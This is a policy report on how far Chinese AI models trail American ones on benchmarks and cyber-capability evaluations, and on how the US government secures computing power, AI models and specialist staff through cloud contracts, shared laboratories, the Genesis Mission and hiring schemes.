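| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |

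DeepSeek's model beat Opus 4.6 at school mathematics and came close to it in science, but was far behind at abstract puzzles, rewriting programs and hacking. A single ability score doesn't show these differences, because it is calculated as if tasks differed only in difficulty.

The measured gap between American and Chinese AI depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek picked for its own technical report, its V4 Pro looked level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

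Some developers objected to CAISI's choice. Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026), a post on a technology blog, describes a popular forum thread that called the evaluation a "hit piece" because it used tests that outsiders could not see. The complaint has some merit, because CAISI wrote PortBench itself, had not yet published a full description of it, and belongs to a government that wants American companies to stay ahead.

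But it makes sense to keep test questions secret, because developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen. CAISI also committed to its set of tests before it had the results. The gap does not depend on PortBench alone. An outside foundation maintains the abstract puzzles, and the hacking challenges are public, although CAISI estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from only some of them.

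The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) provides a partial check, since it used its own hacking tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that V4 Pro was five months behind on short tasks and more than seven months behind in simulated attacks on a network. GLM-5.2, a newer model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was four months behind on the short tasks and just under seven in the simulated attacks. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

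CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives a similar estimate. It found that the model matched an American model from six months earlier in overall ability and one from four months earlier in hacking.

### Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and many people concluded that the gap between American and Chinese AI had almost closed. Moonshot said the model performed "competitively" with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, then the most advanced model widely on sale, as Gordon (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 behind only Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued in "China has caught up in frontier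 AI" that Kimi K3 had overturned the usual estimate that China was six to eight months behind.

A week after the release, CAISI and AISI published joint results that were much less flattering. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests:

- In ExploitBench, a model receives a known flaw in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, and has to build an attack that uses it. There are 41 flaws. The strongest American models took full control of the target in about 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 never did.
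- In "The Last Ones", a model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 machines in 32 steps, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. The strongest American models reached step 28.5 on average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best American models managed six and seven.

These figures are preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes ran only some of their usual tests, and they based their overall hacking score for Kimi K3 on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network also had nobody defending it.

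Fedasiuk and the two institutes may both be right, since they looked at different abilities. A company that wants help with reports and code might barely notice the difference between Kimi K3 and the best American model, but a network defender or an intelligence agency would.

A model that is well behind can still be dangerous. The institutes switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. Weaker models can also be cheaper to use. In AISI's earlier tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by November Z.ai's GLM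 5.3 had built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, by studying fixes that had not yet reached users.

### What a gap of 2.7% means

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, described the gap between the top American and Chinese models as "effectively closed". China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the best American model's lead at 2.7% in March 2026.

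That percentage comes from Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. The best American model had a rating of about 1,500, which was 39 points above the best Chinese one. On such a scale, the higher-rated model's expected share of the votes is:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

People preferred the American answer about 56% of the time, a small but real advantage. The 2.7% gap in ratings doesn't measure the size of that advantage, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Arena could add 1,000 points to every rating without changing any of its predictions, and the gap would then be 1.6%.

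Arena uses the same formula as CAISI, in which 400 points multiply the odds by ten. Yet CAISI found a gap of 460 points weeks later. The results differ partly because the models were different, but mainly because Arena's users mostly ask for things that both models do well, so their votes often depend on style. CAISI's hardest tasks have a right answer that the weaker model usually fails to reach.

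Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, put the gap at an average of 10% to 15% over the year to spring 2026, 9% in May and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October the figure was about 3%, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash. The trend is informative, but such figures can make two models look closer than they are when both score near full marks. On CAISI's science test, GPT-5.5 scored only six percentage points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro, but DeepSeek's model got more than twice as many questions wrong.

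A gap measured in months is easier to understand, but when American developers improve quickly, a constant lag hides a growing difference in ability. Two American models from April 2026 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking skill that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag did not show whether Chinese developers would match those jumps on the same schedule.

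### October to December 2026

For about three months after Kimi K3, Chinese companies released only cheaper, faster models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released new flagships. Moonshot ended the lull on 23 October with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index, three points behind Claude Opus 5.5. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that no open-weight model had come so close to the frontier before.

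Six weeks later the same model looked much further behind. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, published on 4 December, gives it a score of 46 or 47, 11 or 12 points behind the leaders. Kimi K3.1 Pro had not become worse, so its lower score presumably reflects harder tests. American models had also improved. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index, up from its predecessor's 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

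AISI ran new simulated attacks and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which dates from June, so the lag was about four months at release. AISI concluded in a December post, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that the gap had broadly held while both sides improved.

Chinese experts also disagree about the gap. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that it had shrunk from two or three years to two or three months. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor who helped found Z.ai, said earlier in 2026 that it might actually be widening.

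### Chips and copying

Tang worries about computing power. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined.

A developer with a tenth of its rivals' compute can try to close the gap by inventing more efficient methods, but those rivals also employ excellent researchers and can run more experiments. It can also copy ideas that others have published or leaked, but its rivals can copy its ideas too, especially when its models are open.

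Distillation, training a model on a better model's answers, is more promising because it mostly helps whoever is behind. Epoch AI thinks it might cut the compute a developer needs severalfold, though probably not tenfold. It also works less well for smaller models. DeepSeek used its R1 model, which scored 71.5% on graduate science questions, to train several smaller models. One with 32 billion parameters (adjustable weights) scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.

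Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and government documents in November 2026. Its story, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes increasingly sophisticated ways of training on the output of American models. Earlier in the year, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites Kimi K3's weak hacking results as some support for the accusation. A possible explanation is that American companies restrict what their models will say about hacking, so a developer copying those models would collect fewer good answers to learn from. But a developer that did no copying could have the same weakness.

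American companies and officials then restricted both routes. OpenAI and Anthropic got better at detecting and blocking distillation. On 19 November a Commerce Department rule began to require licences for Chinese companies to use large amounts of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Those data centres had let the companies use Nvidia processors without importing them.

Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say US restrictions are already slowing Chinese labs. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. It missed that date partly because distillation was blocked, and the chip rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing.

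Slower releases would widen the average gap between Chinese and American models. Suppose a Chinese developer's new model is four months behind the leading American models on the day it comes out. If American progress continues, the model will be ten months behind when its replacement arrives half a year later, so the average lag is seven months. With a year between releases, the lag would reach 16 months and average ten. In practice, other Chinese developers would release models in between, which would keep China's overall lag lower. The gap is smallest just after a release, which helps explain why claims that China has caught up tend to appear in the week of a major one.

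The restrictions may not be decisive. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site ifeng, She Zongming points out that Moonshot improved its model after Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's gains to its own design work. Some chips also reach China despite the controls. Stewart (2026), in an October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of them through Malaysia. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro before the November rule took effect, so the rule's effect on the gap will only become visible in 2027's models.

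### What the Chinese armed forces use

China has a policy called military-civil fusion, which aims to make civilian companies, universities and research available to the armed forces. American officials often take it to mean that anything a Chinese company builds effectively belongs to the army. Published contracts suggest a looser arrangement, in which the army advertises for what it wants and many kinds of organisation compete to supply it.

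CSET researchers examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. The biggest individual winners were state-owned defence groups and research institutes with long-standing military ties. But of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. The notices leave out secret purchases, and a count of contracts treats a small software job the same as a major weapons programme.

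Most of these suppliers do not develop frontier models, and there is less evidence on the leading labs. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Zhipu on a trade blacklist for allegedly helping modernise China's military, which the company disputed. In June 2025 an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was willingly supporting military and intelligence work, and that its name appeared more than 150 times in procurement records for the armed forces and defence industry.

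A tender that mentions DeepSeek does not show that the company sold anything. Because DeepSeek publishes its weights, a defence contractor can download a model, adapt it and sell the result without contacting the company. In 2024, Chinese military researchers described a tool for gathering and processing intelligence that they had similarly built on Llama, an American model that Meta had published under terms that forbade military use.

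It is unclear how widely Chinese military units use such tools. In *Red Lines* (2026), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, puts Chinese models three to 12 months behind American ones and considers them good enough to help with intelligence analysis and operational planning. But it finds that the Chinese military has not yet deployed them widely, because they use a lot of energy and respond slowly. A shortage of chips would make both problems worse.

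### What the gap says about partnership

American companies built their lead mainly with private money, so it is poor evidence that government partnership works. The leading Chinese labs have stayed within a few months of the American companies, but working closely with the army does not seem to be the reason.

The gap also measures the models companies have released, rather than the ones soldiers and analysts can use. Suppose a Chinese unit downloads a model seven months behind the frontier and has it working in a month. If an American agency takes nine months to approve and install the best American model, its analysts will be using older technology than the Chinese unit. A seven-month lead therefore helps a government only if it takes less than seven months longer than its rival to adopt a new model.

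Washington can also protect the companies' lead through the chip rule, which needs no cooperation from developers, unlike the joint work against distillation that NSPM-11 orders. If Chinese releases slow down in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the delay came from the agencies' help rather than from the chip rule or the companies' own defences.

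## Access to private computing power and models

Pilz and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, gathered data on AI supercomputers worldwide and sorted them by owner. Companies held less than 40% of the computing power in 2019 and about 80% in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. The rest had mixed ownership. The data cover only 10% to 20% of such machines, but the real shift was probably larger because governments publish more about their machines than companies do.

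The performance of the best public machines grew 1.9-fold a year, compared with 2.7-fold for the best company machines. By March 2025 the largest known public machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had about the performance of 44,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or 22% of that of xAI's Colossus. It would have roughly 3% of the performance of Colossus's successor, Colossus 2.

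Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share alone at about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their chips from such companies, so an agency that wants to run an OpenAI model may need separate agreements with OpenAI and a cloud company.

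Governments have six main ways to get access:

| Route | Who owns the machines | Who may use them | In a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented cloud capacity | The cloud company | Any paying customer | The agency keeps what it has reserved and competes for the rest |
| Company models on classified networks | Usually a cloud company | Staff with security clearance | The installed copy keeps running, but updates need the developer |
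| Jointly built laboratory machines | Depends on the agreement | Laboratory scientists and the companies | Depends on how the agreement divides the time |
| Private data centres on federal land | The company, while the government owns the land | Mostly the company's customers | The government can count only on its agreed share |
| Donated compute credits | The donor | Researchers in the programme | The credits may run out, and the donor need not renew them |
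| Government-owned facilities | The government | Whoever the government chooses | The government decides whose work comes first |

### Renting chips and running company models

Renting is the simplest way for a government to get computing power. The Pentagon's main cloud contract, signed in December 2022 with a ceiling of $9 billion, lets its offices order computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. A cloud customer can reserve chips and pay for them whether or not it uses them, or take whatever is available at the time. Relying on what is available is risky for an agency that has to plan for emergencies, because a large cyberattack would send banks and hospitals looking for extra computing in the same week. The government can use the Defense Production Act to have its orders filled first, but a cloud company with no spare chips can only comply by cutting off another customer.

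The War Department's announcement of 1 May 2026, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, names the eight companies putting AI on the department's classified networks: SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI, the maker of Grok), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the start-up Reflection. The agreements cover networks at two "impact levels", the Pentagon's grades for how sensitive a system's data are. Level 6 is for secret data. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), Level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems.

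Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the Pentagon's technology, said he wanted a mixture of proprietary models, open-source models and infrastructure. The mixture matters in a crisis because no supplier can take back an open model whose weights the department holds on its own machines. A proprietary model on an isolated network will also keep running if the link to its developer fails, but it will gradually fall behind the public version.

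When the department announced the list of companies, some were still negotiating their contracts, and the department did not say when the models would be available or what it would pay for them. In July Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the defence secretary to ask for the terms. She complained that Congress had learned little beyond the phrase "lawful operational use", and asked why the department had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a model to the public (Warren, 2026).

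### Security approval

Before staff can use a model on a government network, a senior official has to sign an authority to operate, a document accepting the security risk. The agency first decides how sensitive the data are, which determines the security controls the system needs. The company then shows that it meets them, for example that it encrypts data and limits access to the machines. Assessors test those claims before the official signs, and monitoring continues afterwards. For classified work, the company also needs separate facilities and staff with clearances.

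This takes time even for unclassified work. In June 2026 OpenAI expected ChatGPT to reach GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, in "early July", Konkel and Kelley (2026) reported in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*. It arrived on 31 August after months of security testing, according to Tucker (2026) in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. The delay of about eight weeks would use up a quarter to a half of a four-to-eight-month lead over Chinese models. It may still have been worthwhile if the testers found a serious flaw.

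Approval does not guarantee that staff get everything the public gets. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites an anonymous official who estimated that they could do as much in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil could not connect to the official's inbox, and other programs could not use its models. The estimate comes from one person, but it reflects a real difference between having a model and having it built into daily work.

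The overall numbers are better for the Pentagon. By September, 1.7 million of its 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil and about 500,000 were using it heavily, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026). When the second Trump administration took office, about 80,000 were using generative AI, with models developed in places such as the Air Force's research laboratory. AI use rose almost everywhere over the same period, so company models don't account for the whole increase. Even so, this is some of the best evidence that partnership speeds up adoption.

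### Depending on a few suppliers

The Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in February 2026 over limits on how the military could use Claude, which was then the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks. Michael told reporters that by 10 September about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Changing suppliers thus took about seven months, with strong political backing. Michael also said that relying on one model would have been a mistake even without the dispute, because any developer can fall behind.

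Eight suppliers are safer than one, but some depend on others. OpenAI gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and a smaller cloud company, CoreWeave. Microsoft and Oracle are also on the Pentagon's list, so trouble at either could affect OpenAI as well. Most of the companies also buy chips from Nvidia, which is on the list too.

The models are not always interchangeable, either. Breaking Defense noted in May that the National Security Agency was reportedly still using Anthropic's Mythos, a model unusually good at hacking, despite the administration's ban. If that report is right, the agency best placed to judge hacking skill did not think another supplier's model would be an adequate substitute.

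### Shared laboratories and leased land

The Department of Energy's laboratories used to specify a supercomputer, buy it and run it for their own scientists. In October 2025 the department announced a faster arrangement with the chipmaker AMD for two machines at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. The laboratory would house them, companies would supply the equipment and much of the capital, and both sides would share the computing time. Nvidia and Oracle agreed to build a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. Such arrangements save the government money and time, but the laboratories' scientists get only part of the computing time.

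The Army plans to go further by leasing out land. In March 2026 it chose the investment firm Carlyle to negotiate for a data centre on about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, Texas, and CyrusOne for one on about 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground, Utah. The companies would finance, build, run and eventually dismantle the centres at no upfront cost to taxpayers, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026) reports that the leases would run for 50 years. In return, the Army would get a dedicated portion of each centre's computing power, according to The Washington Times (2026).

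The deal's value depends on the size of that portion. The Army wants about 100 megawatts of computing at Fort Bliss in 2027, and the whole complex would need 3 gigawatts by 2029, according to the Texas Tribune (2026). Colossus used about 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips, or 1.5 kilowatts each. At that rate, an illustrative 5% share of a 3-gigawatt site would run about 100,000 chips, more than twice El Capitan's equivalent.

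Owning the land also gives the government some control. The law firm Perkins Coie's guide, *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (2026), notes that agencies may keep regulatory authority and the right to inspect. But a data centre on a military base is not necessarily secure. Veronica Escobar, who represents El Paso in Congress, objected in May that the Army had not finished its anti-terrorism assessments for a site beside the Fort Bliss fence. Escobar (2026) also questioned how a city short of water would cope, and whether residents would have to pay for grid improvements.

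The Department of Energy has chosen four of its own sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, for similar projects. NNSA (2026) announced in July that the contractor Amentum had won the right to negotiate a lease at Savannah River, the South Carolina site, for a one-gigawatt centre with its own power supply.

### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, a science programme, is the largest American attempt to combine public and private compute. President Trump launched it on 24 November 2025 with Executive Order 14363, which put the Department of Energy in charge, working with the White House science office. Babin (2025), chairman of the House science committee, welcomed it as an effort to build the world's most advanced platform for scientific discovery. The programme's stated goal is to double scientific productivity within a decade.

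The order calls for a platform that connects the laboratories' supercomputers with secure commercial clouds. According to passages quoted by Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer, researchers would train scientific models on the government's data, then use AI agents to test hypotheses and automate parts of the research. For example, the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems is leading a project to build a "digital twin" of its demonstration fusion machine, a simulation on which engineers can try settings before risking the real equipment.

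*Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that the first $320 million, in December 2025, went largely to the national laboratories. FedScoop reported that the money paid for a shared science cloud, groups of institutions that would build models, and the preparation of decades of laboratory data for training. In February 2026 the department set up the Genesis Mission Consortium, through which companies and public researchers pool expertise in working groups.

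A competition worth $293 million followed, and in July the Department of Energy selected 278 projects. *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) lists 168 led by universities, 87 by national laboratories, 19 by companies and four by non-profits. The largest is a three-year, $60 million project to make nuclear plants quicker to build and cheaper to run. More companies (157) than universities (142) take part, partly because the rules required large teams to include a private partner.

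By October there were 297 projects. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) describes 12 larger awards worth $159 million in total, including the fusion simulation, a University of California project on mapping underground heat and a Fermilab project on chips that survive radiation and extreme cold. Most of this work is civilian, but the White House's NSPM-11 also ordered the Energy Department to use Genesis for national security missions.

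Researchers and officials disagree about where the money for Genesis comes from. Almeida (2026) wrote on a software vendor's blog that nuclear physicists at the national laboratories learned in March that their budgets would fall by about a third because the department was moving money to Genesis. Congress had kept the department's science budget fairly steady. Zhang (2026) writes in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Darío Gil, the under secretary who runs the mission, rejects reports that his office is diverting research funds.

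The claim of a one-third cut comes from a vendor's blog and needs better evidence, but the general worry is reasonable. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, found that most Genesis money comes out of the department's regular budget, including that of the Office of Science, which gets about $8 billion a year. If that budget stays flat while Genesis grows within it, other programmes will have to shrink. Physicists who use AI might get some of the money back through Genesis awards, but those who have little use for AI in their experiments would not.

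The largest reported figure for Genesis may include money that was already being spent. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion, but according to IFP, some Genesis work was already under way with Office of Science funding. New money has been harder to secure. *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) reported in April that agencies leading the effort faced budget cuts. The president's 2027 budget requested $1.2 billion for an Energy Department office of AI and quantum computing, which would help build supercomputers for Genesis, but the House signalled that it would not provide the money. In November, Gil was still asking Congress for more funding, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson,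 2026).

### What a $2.4 billion pledge buys

Companies have offered to fill part of the gap. In October 2026, 11 of them pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits to the consortium (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*). Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. The department had announced more than $800 million in partner commitments in July, and the new total may include some of that.

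One way to gauge the pledge is to assume that all of it is computing time and that an H100 chip rents for $3 an hour. That price is a round figure, since rents vary with contract length and market conditions.

$2.4 billion ÷ $3 = 800 million chip-hours

A year has 8,760 hours, so 800 million chip-hours would keep about 91,000 chips running non-stop for a year, roughly twice the equivalent of El Capitan. Colossus 2 could deliver that many chip-hours in a little over three weeks. The same money would run 137,000 chips for a year at $2 per chip-hour, or about 68,000 at $4.

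The real amount of computing is almost certainly smaller. The pledge includes software, which a company can copy for another user at very little cost. The donors also set the prices, and a company may value its credits at the full list price when a large customer would have negotiated a discount. If half the pledge were software, and the credits were priced at twice what a large customer would pay, the total would fall by three-quarters, leaving researchers with 200 million chip-hours, or about 23,000 chips for a year. Both proportions are guesses.

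The donors have commercial reasons to give. Nvidia and AMD account for more than 60% of the pledge, and scientists who write their software for one company's chips will find it expensive to switch to another's. The computing is still useful, and may matter more to a laboratory with an idle research team than the donors' motives do. But the department should not plan permanent programmes around donated credits, because it would have to pay the normal price once they ran out.

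### Building secure facilities

A government that owns its machines avoids most of these problems. Section 4(b) of NSPM-11 gave the president's science adviser and budget director 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to draw up a roadmap for giving every part of the national security enterprise enough advanced computing. The White House said the roadmap should include new high-security AI facilities and a test range where agencies could try out AI for security missions. It is unclear whether officials finished the roadmap, and Congress would have to fund the facilities.

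Secure centres would be expensive. The hardware for Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion, or $35,000 per chip. At that price, a secure centre with 50,000 chips would need $1.75 billion of hardware, excluding the building and electricity. The entire $1.2 billion that the president requested for the Energy Department's new office would buy about 34,000 chips. Newer chips do more computing per dollar, but they also make older chips obsolete sooner.

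Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that the department lacked the computing capacity it needed and that industry was short as well. Stanley wants staff to use smaller models where they are good enough, which would leave more chips for difficult work.

Suppose a war would triple the agencies' need for computing. If they owned enough for the war, two-thirds of their chips would sit idle in peacetime. If they owned only enough for peacetime, they would have to find the rest just when everyone else wanted it. A sensible compromise would be to let scientists use the spare chips, with security work taking priority when needed. Genesis could supply plenty of scientific work, provided that the machines and data were kept separate enough for both kinds of user.

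### Europe's gigafactories

Many other governments are trying to secure computing power. Infrastructure makes up 59% of the projects in *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a tracker from the Center for a New American Security, and governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024.

The European Union's plan is among the most ambitious. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed four or five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, and a €20 billion fund to help build them. In November 2026 the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that Commission president Ursula von der Leyen now expected seven gigafactories for about €30 billion. That sum is a little less than Anthropic would spend on compute and infrastructure in a year at its latest rate.

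Under the Commission's plan, private investors would pay most of the cost of a gigafactory, and the EU and member states would contribute part in return for computing time. This resembles the Army's leases, except that European governments would put in money as well as land or permits. The Army wants computing for its own missions, while the Commission mainly wants European companies and researchers to train large models without depending on American clouds. They would still depend on American chips, because no European company makes a competitive alternative to Nvidia's.

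## Access to private expertise

A government that has rented chips and installed a model still needs people who understand how such models work and why they fail, and most of those people work outside government. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), CAISI had slightly over 20 staff in late 2025, while companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employed hundreds of researchers on safety and security. The government's shortage may be less severe than CAISI's size suggests, because the NSA's numbers are secret and one person the institute interviewed thought the national laboratories had more expertise than outsiders realise.

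### Why agencies are short of specialists

Pay is the obvious obstacle. Top researchers at frontier companies can earn more than $1 million a year, and some earn more than $10 million. A federal agency that appoints an outside expert can pay at most the top base rate of the ordinary civil service scale, which was about $163,000 a year in 2025. A researcher earning $1 million would take an 84% pay cut. Some agencies can offer more. The Department of Homeland Security opened a separate pay system for cybersecurity staff in 2021, with a normal ceiling of roughly $250,000, but the same researcher would still take a cut of about three-quarters.

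The institute seems too pessimistic in thinking that keeping hundreds of specialists on competitive salaries would be prohibitively expensive. Two hundred people at $1 million each would cost $200 million a year, less than the $293 million the Energy Department offered in a single Genesis competition. Legal pay ceilings are a bigger obstacle than the budget, and Congress would have to defend paying an engineer two and a half times the president's salary.

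Hiring is also slow. Even the faster routes usually take three to six months. A clearance for secret material typically takes several months, and one for the most sensitive intelligence takes from six months to over a year. An agency can do some of this in parallel, but a researcher who left a laboratory in January might not read a top-secret file until the following winter, and by then the laboratory would probably have released several newer models.

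Many specialists could not get a security clearance, because only US citizens normally qualify. Past drug use deters or disqualifies others, particularly in Silicon Valley. Hiring managers often know too little about AI to judge candidates well, and they tend to look for advanced degrees that some good researchers lack.

### Hiring and borrowing people

In NSPM-11, the White House told agencies to use special hiring and pay powers to recruit AI staff faster. The Institute for Law & AI compared the existing powers and picked out three that suit short-term work:

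| Route | Who can serve | Who pays | How long | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule A, for a "critical hiring need" | Anyone, including company staff | The agency | 30 days, renewable once | No more than 60 days in a year |
| Expert or consultant appointment | Anyone, including company staff | The agency, or the usual employer if the expert waives government pay | Indefinitely, if the work is occasional | Cannot do the work of regular staff |
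| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities and non-profits | Whatever the two sides agree | Two years, renewable once | Closed to staff of for-profit companies |

Schedule A is a list of jobs that agencies can fill without the usual competition. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, can add new categories without asking Congress, so it could create one for AI emergencies fairly quickly.

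The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets a federal agency borrow a researcher from a non-profit. The agency must first certify the organization's non-profit status, unless another agency has already done so. The agency and the organization then agree who will pay the salary, and a charity can cover the cost through the organization. The researcher can lead a project but cannot supervise federal employees.

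This route works well for a university professor or a tester from a non-profit such as METR, which evaluates frontier models. It doesn't work for Anthropic's engineers, because Anthropic counts as a for-profit company even though it is a public benefit corporation. It could also fail in an emergency, because either side can end the loan at any time and a university might want its security expert back when the government needs help. Universities themselves struggle to keep AI researchers, many of whom leave for industry.

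### The US Tech Force

In December 2025, the Trump administration announced the US Tech Force, its largest recruitment scheme. The government had already shed more than 300,000 jobs that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Partners With AI Firms to Build Tech Talent Pipeline* (2025). OPM planned to hire 1,000 early-career engineers, data scientists, project managers and AI experts for two years. More than a dozen companies signed up as partners, including Palantir, which sells data software to the military, and Elon Musk's xAI.

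Tech Force recruits work full time for an agency. Scott Kupor, who runs OPM, contrasted this with the US Digital Service, whose staff moved from project to project, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025). The companies help with training. OPM also asked them to recommend managers who would take a leave of absence to serve, according to a CNN report carried by KTVZ.

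About 500 engineers had started work by 17 November 2026, Robles (2026) reported in *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*. That is twice as many as the Biden administration's AI Talent Surge hired in its first year, by the count in the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*. But Kupor wanted 1,000 recruits by the end of December, so OPM had about six weeks to recruit as many people as it had in the previous 11 months. Curi (2026) reported in *The Trump administration is recruiting AI engineers to defend federal systems* that OPM was still advertising in December, this time for engineers who could use AI to protect federal systems from hackers.

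Newhouse (2026), in *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook*, points out that the Biden administration had also used student job sites, shared vacancies and technology fellowships. The scheme should help agencies with everyday software and with using AI. Only about 7% of federal employees are under 30, so an agency might not otherwise have many people who grew up with these tools. The scheme is less likely to supply someone who has trained a frontier model, because such people are rarely at the start of their careers or willing to take a civil service salary for two years.

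### Executives as Army officers

The US Army has tried to recruit more senior people by asking for much less of their time. In June 2025 it set up Detachment 201, a reserve unit for technology executives. Its first four members were Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer; Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; and Bob McGrew, an adviser to the AI start-up Thinking Machines Lab.

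Three more joined on 10 June 2026, according to *Big Tech execs join Army Reserve as conflict concerns grow* (Stan, 2026). They were Dane Knecht of the internet security company Cloudflare, Sam Pullara of the investment firm Sutter Hill Ventures, and Serkan Piantino, a former Reddit executive who helped found Facebook's AI research laboratory. All seven entered as lieutenant colonels, a rank that career officers usually take more than a decade to reach.

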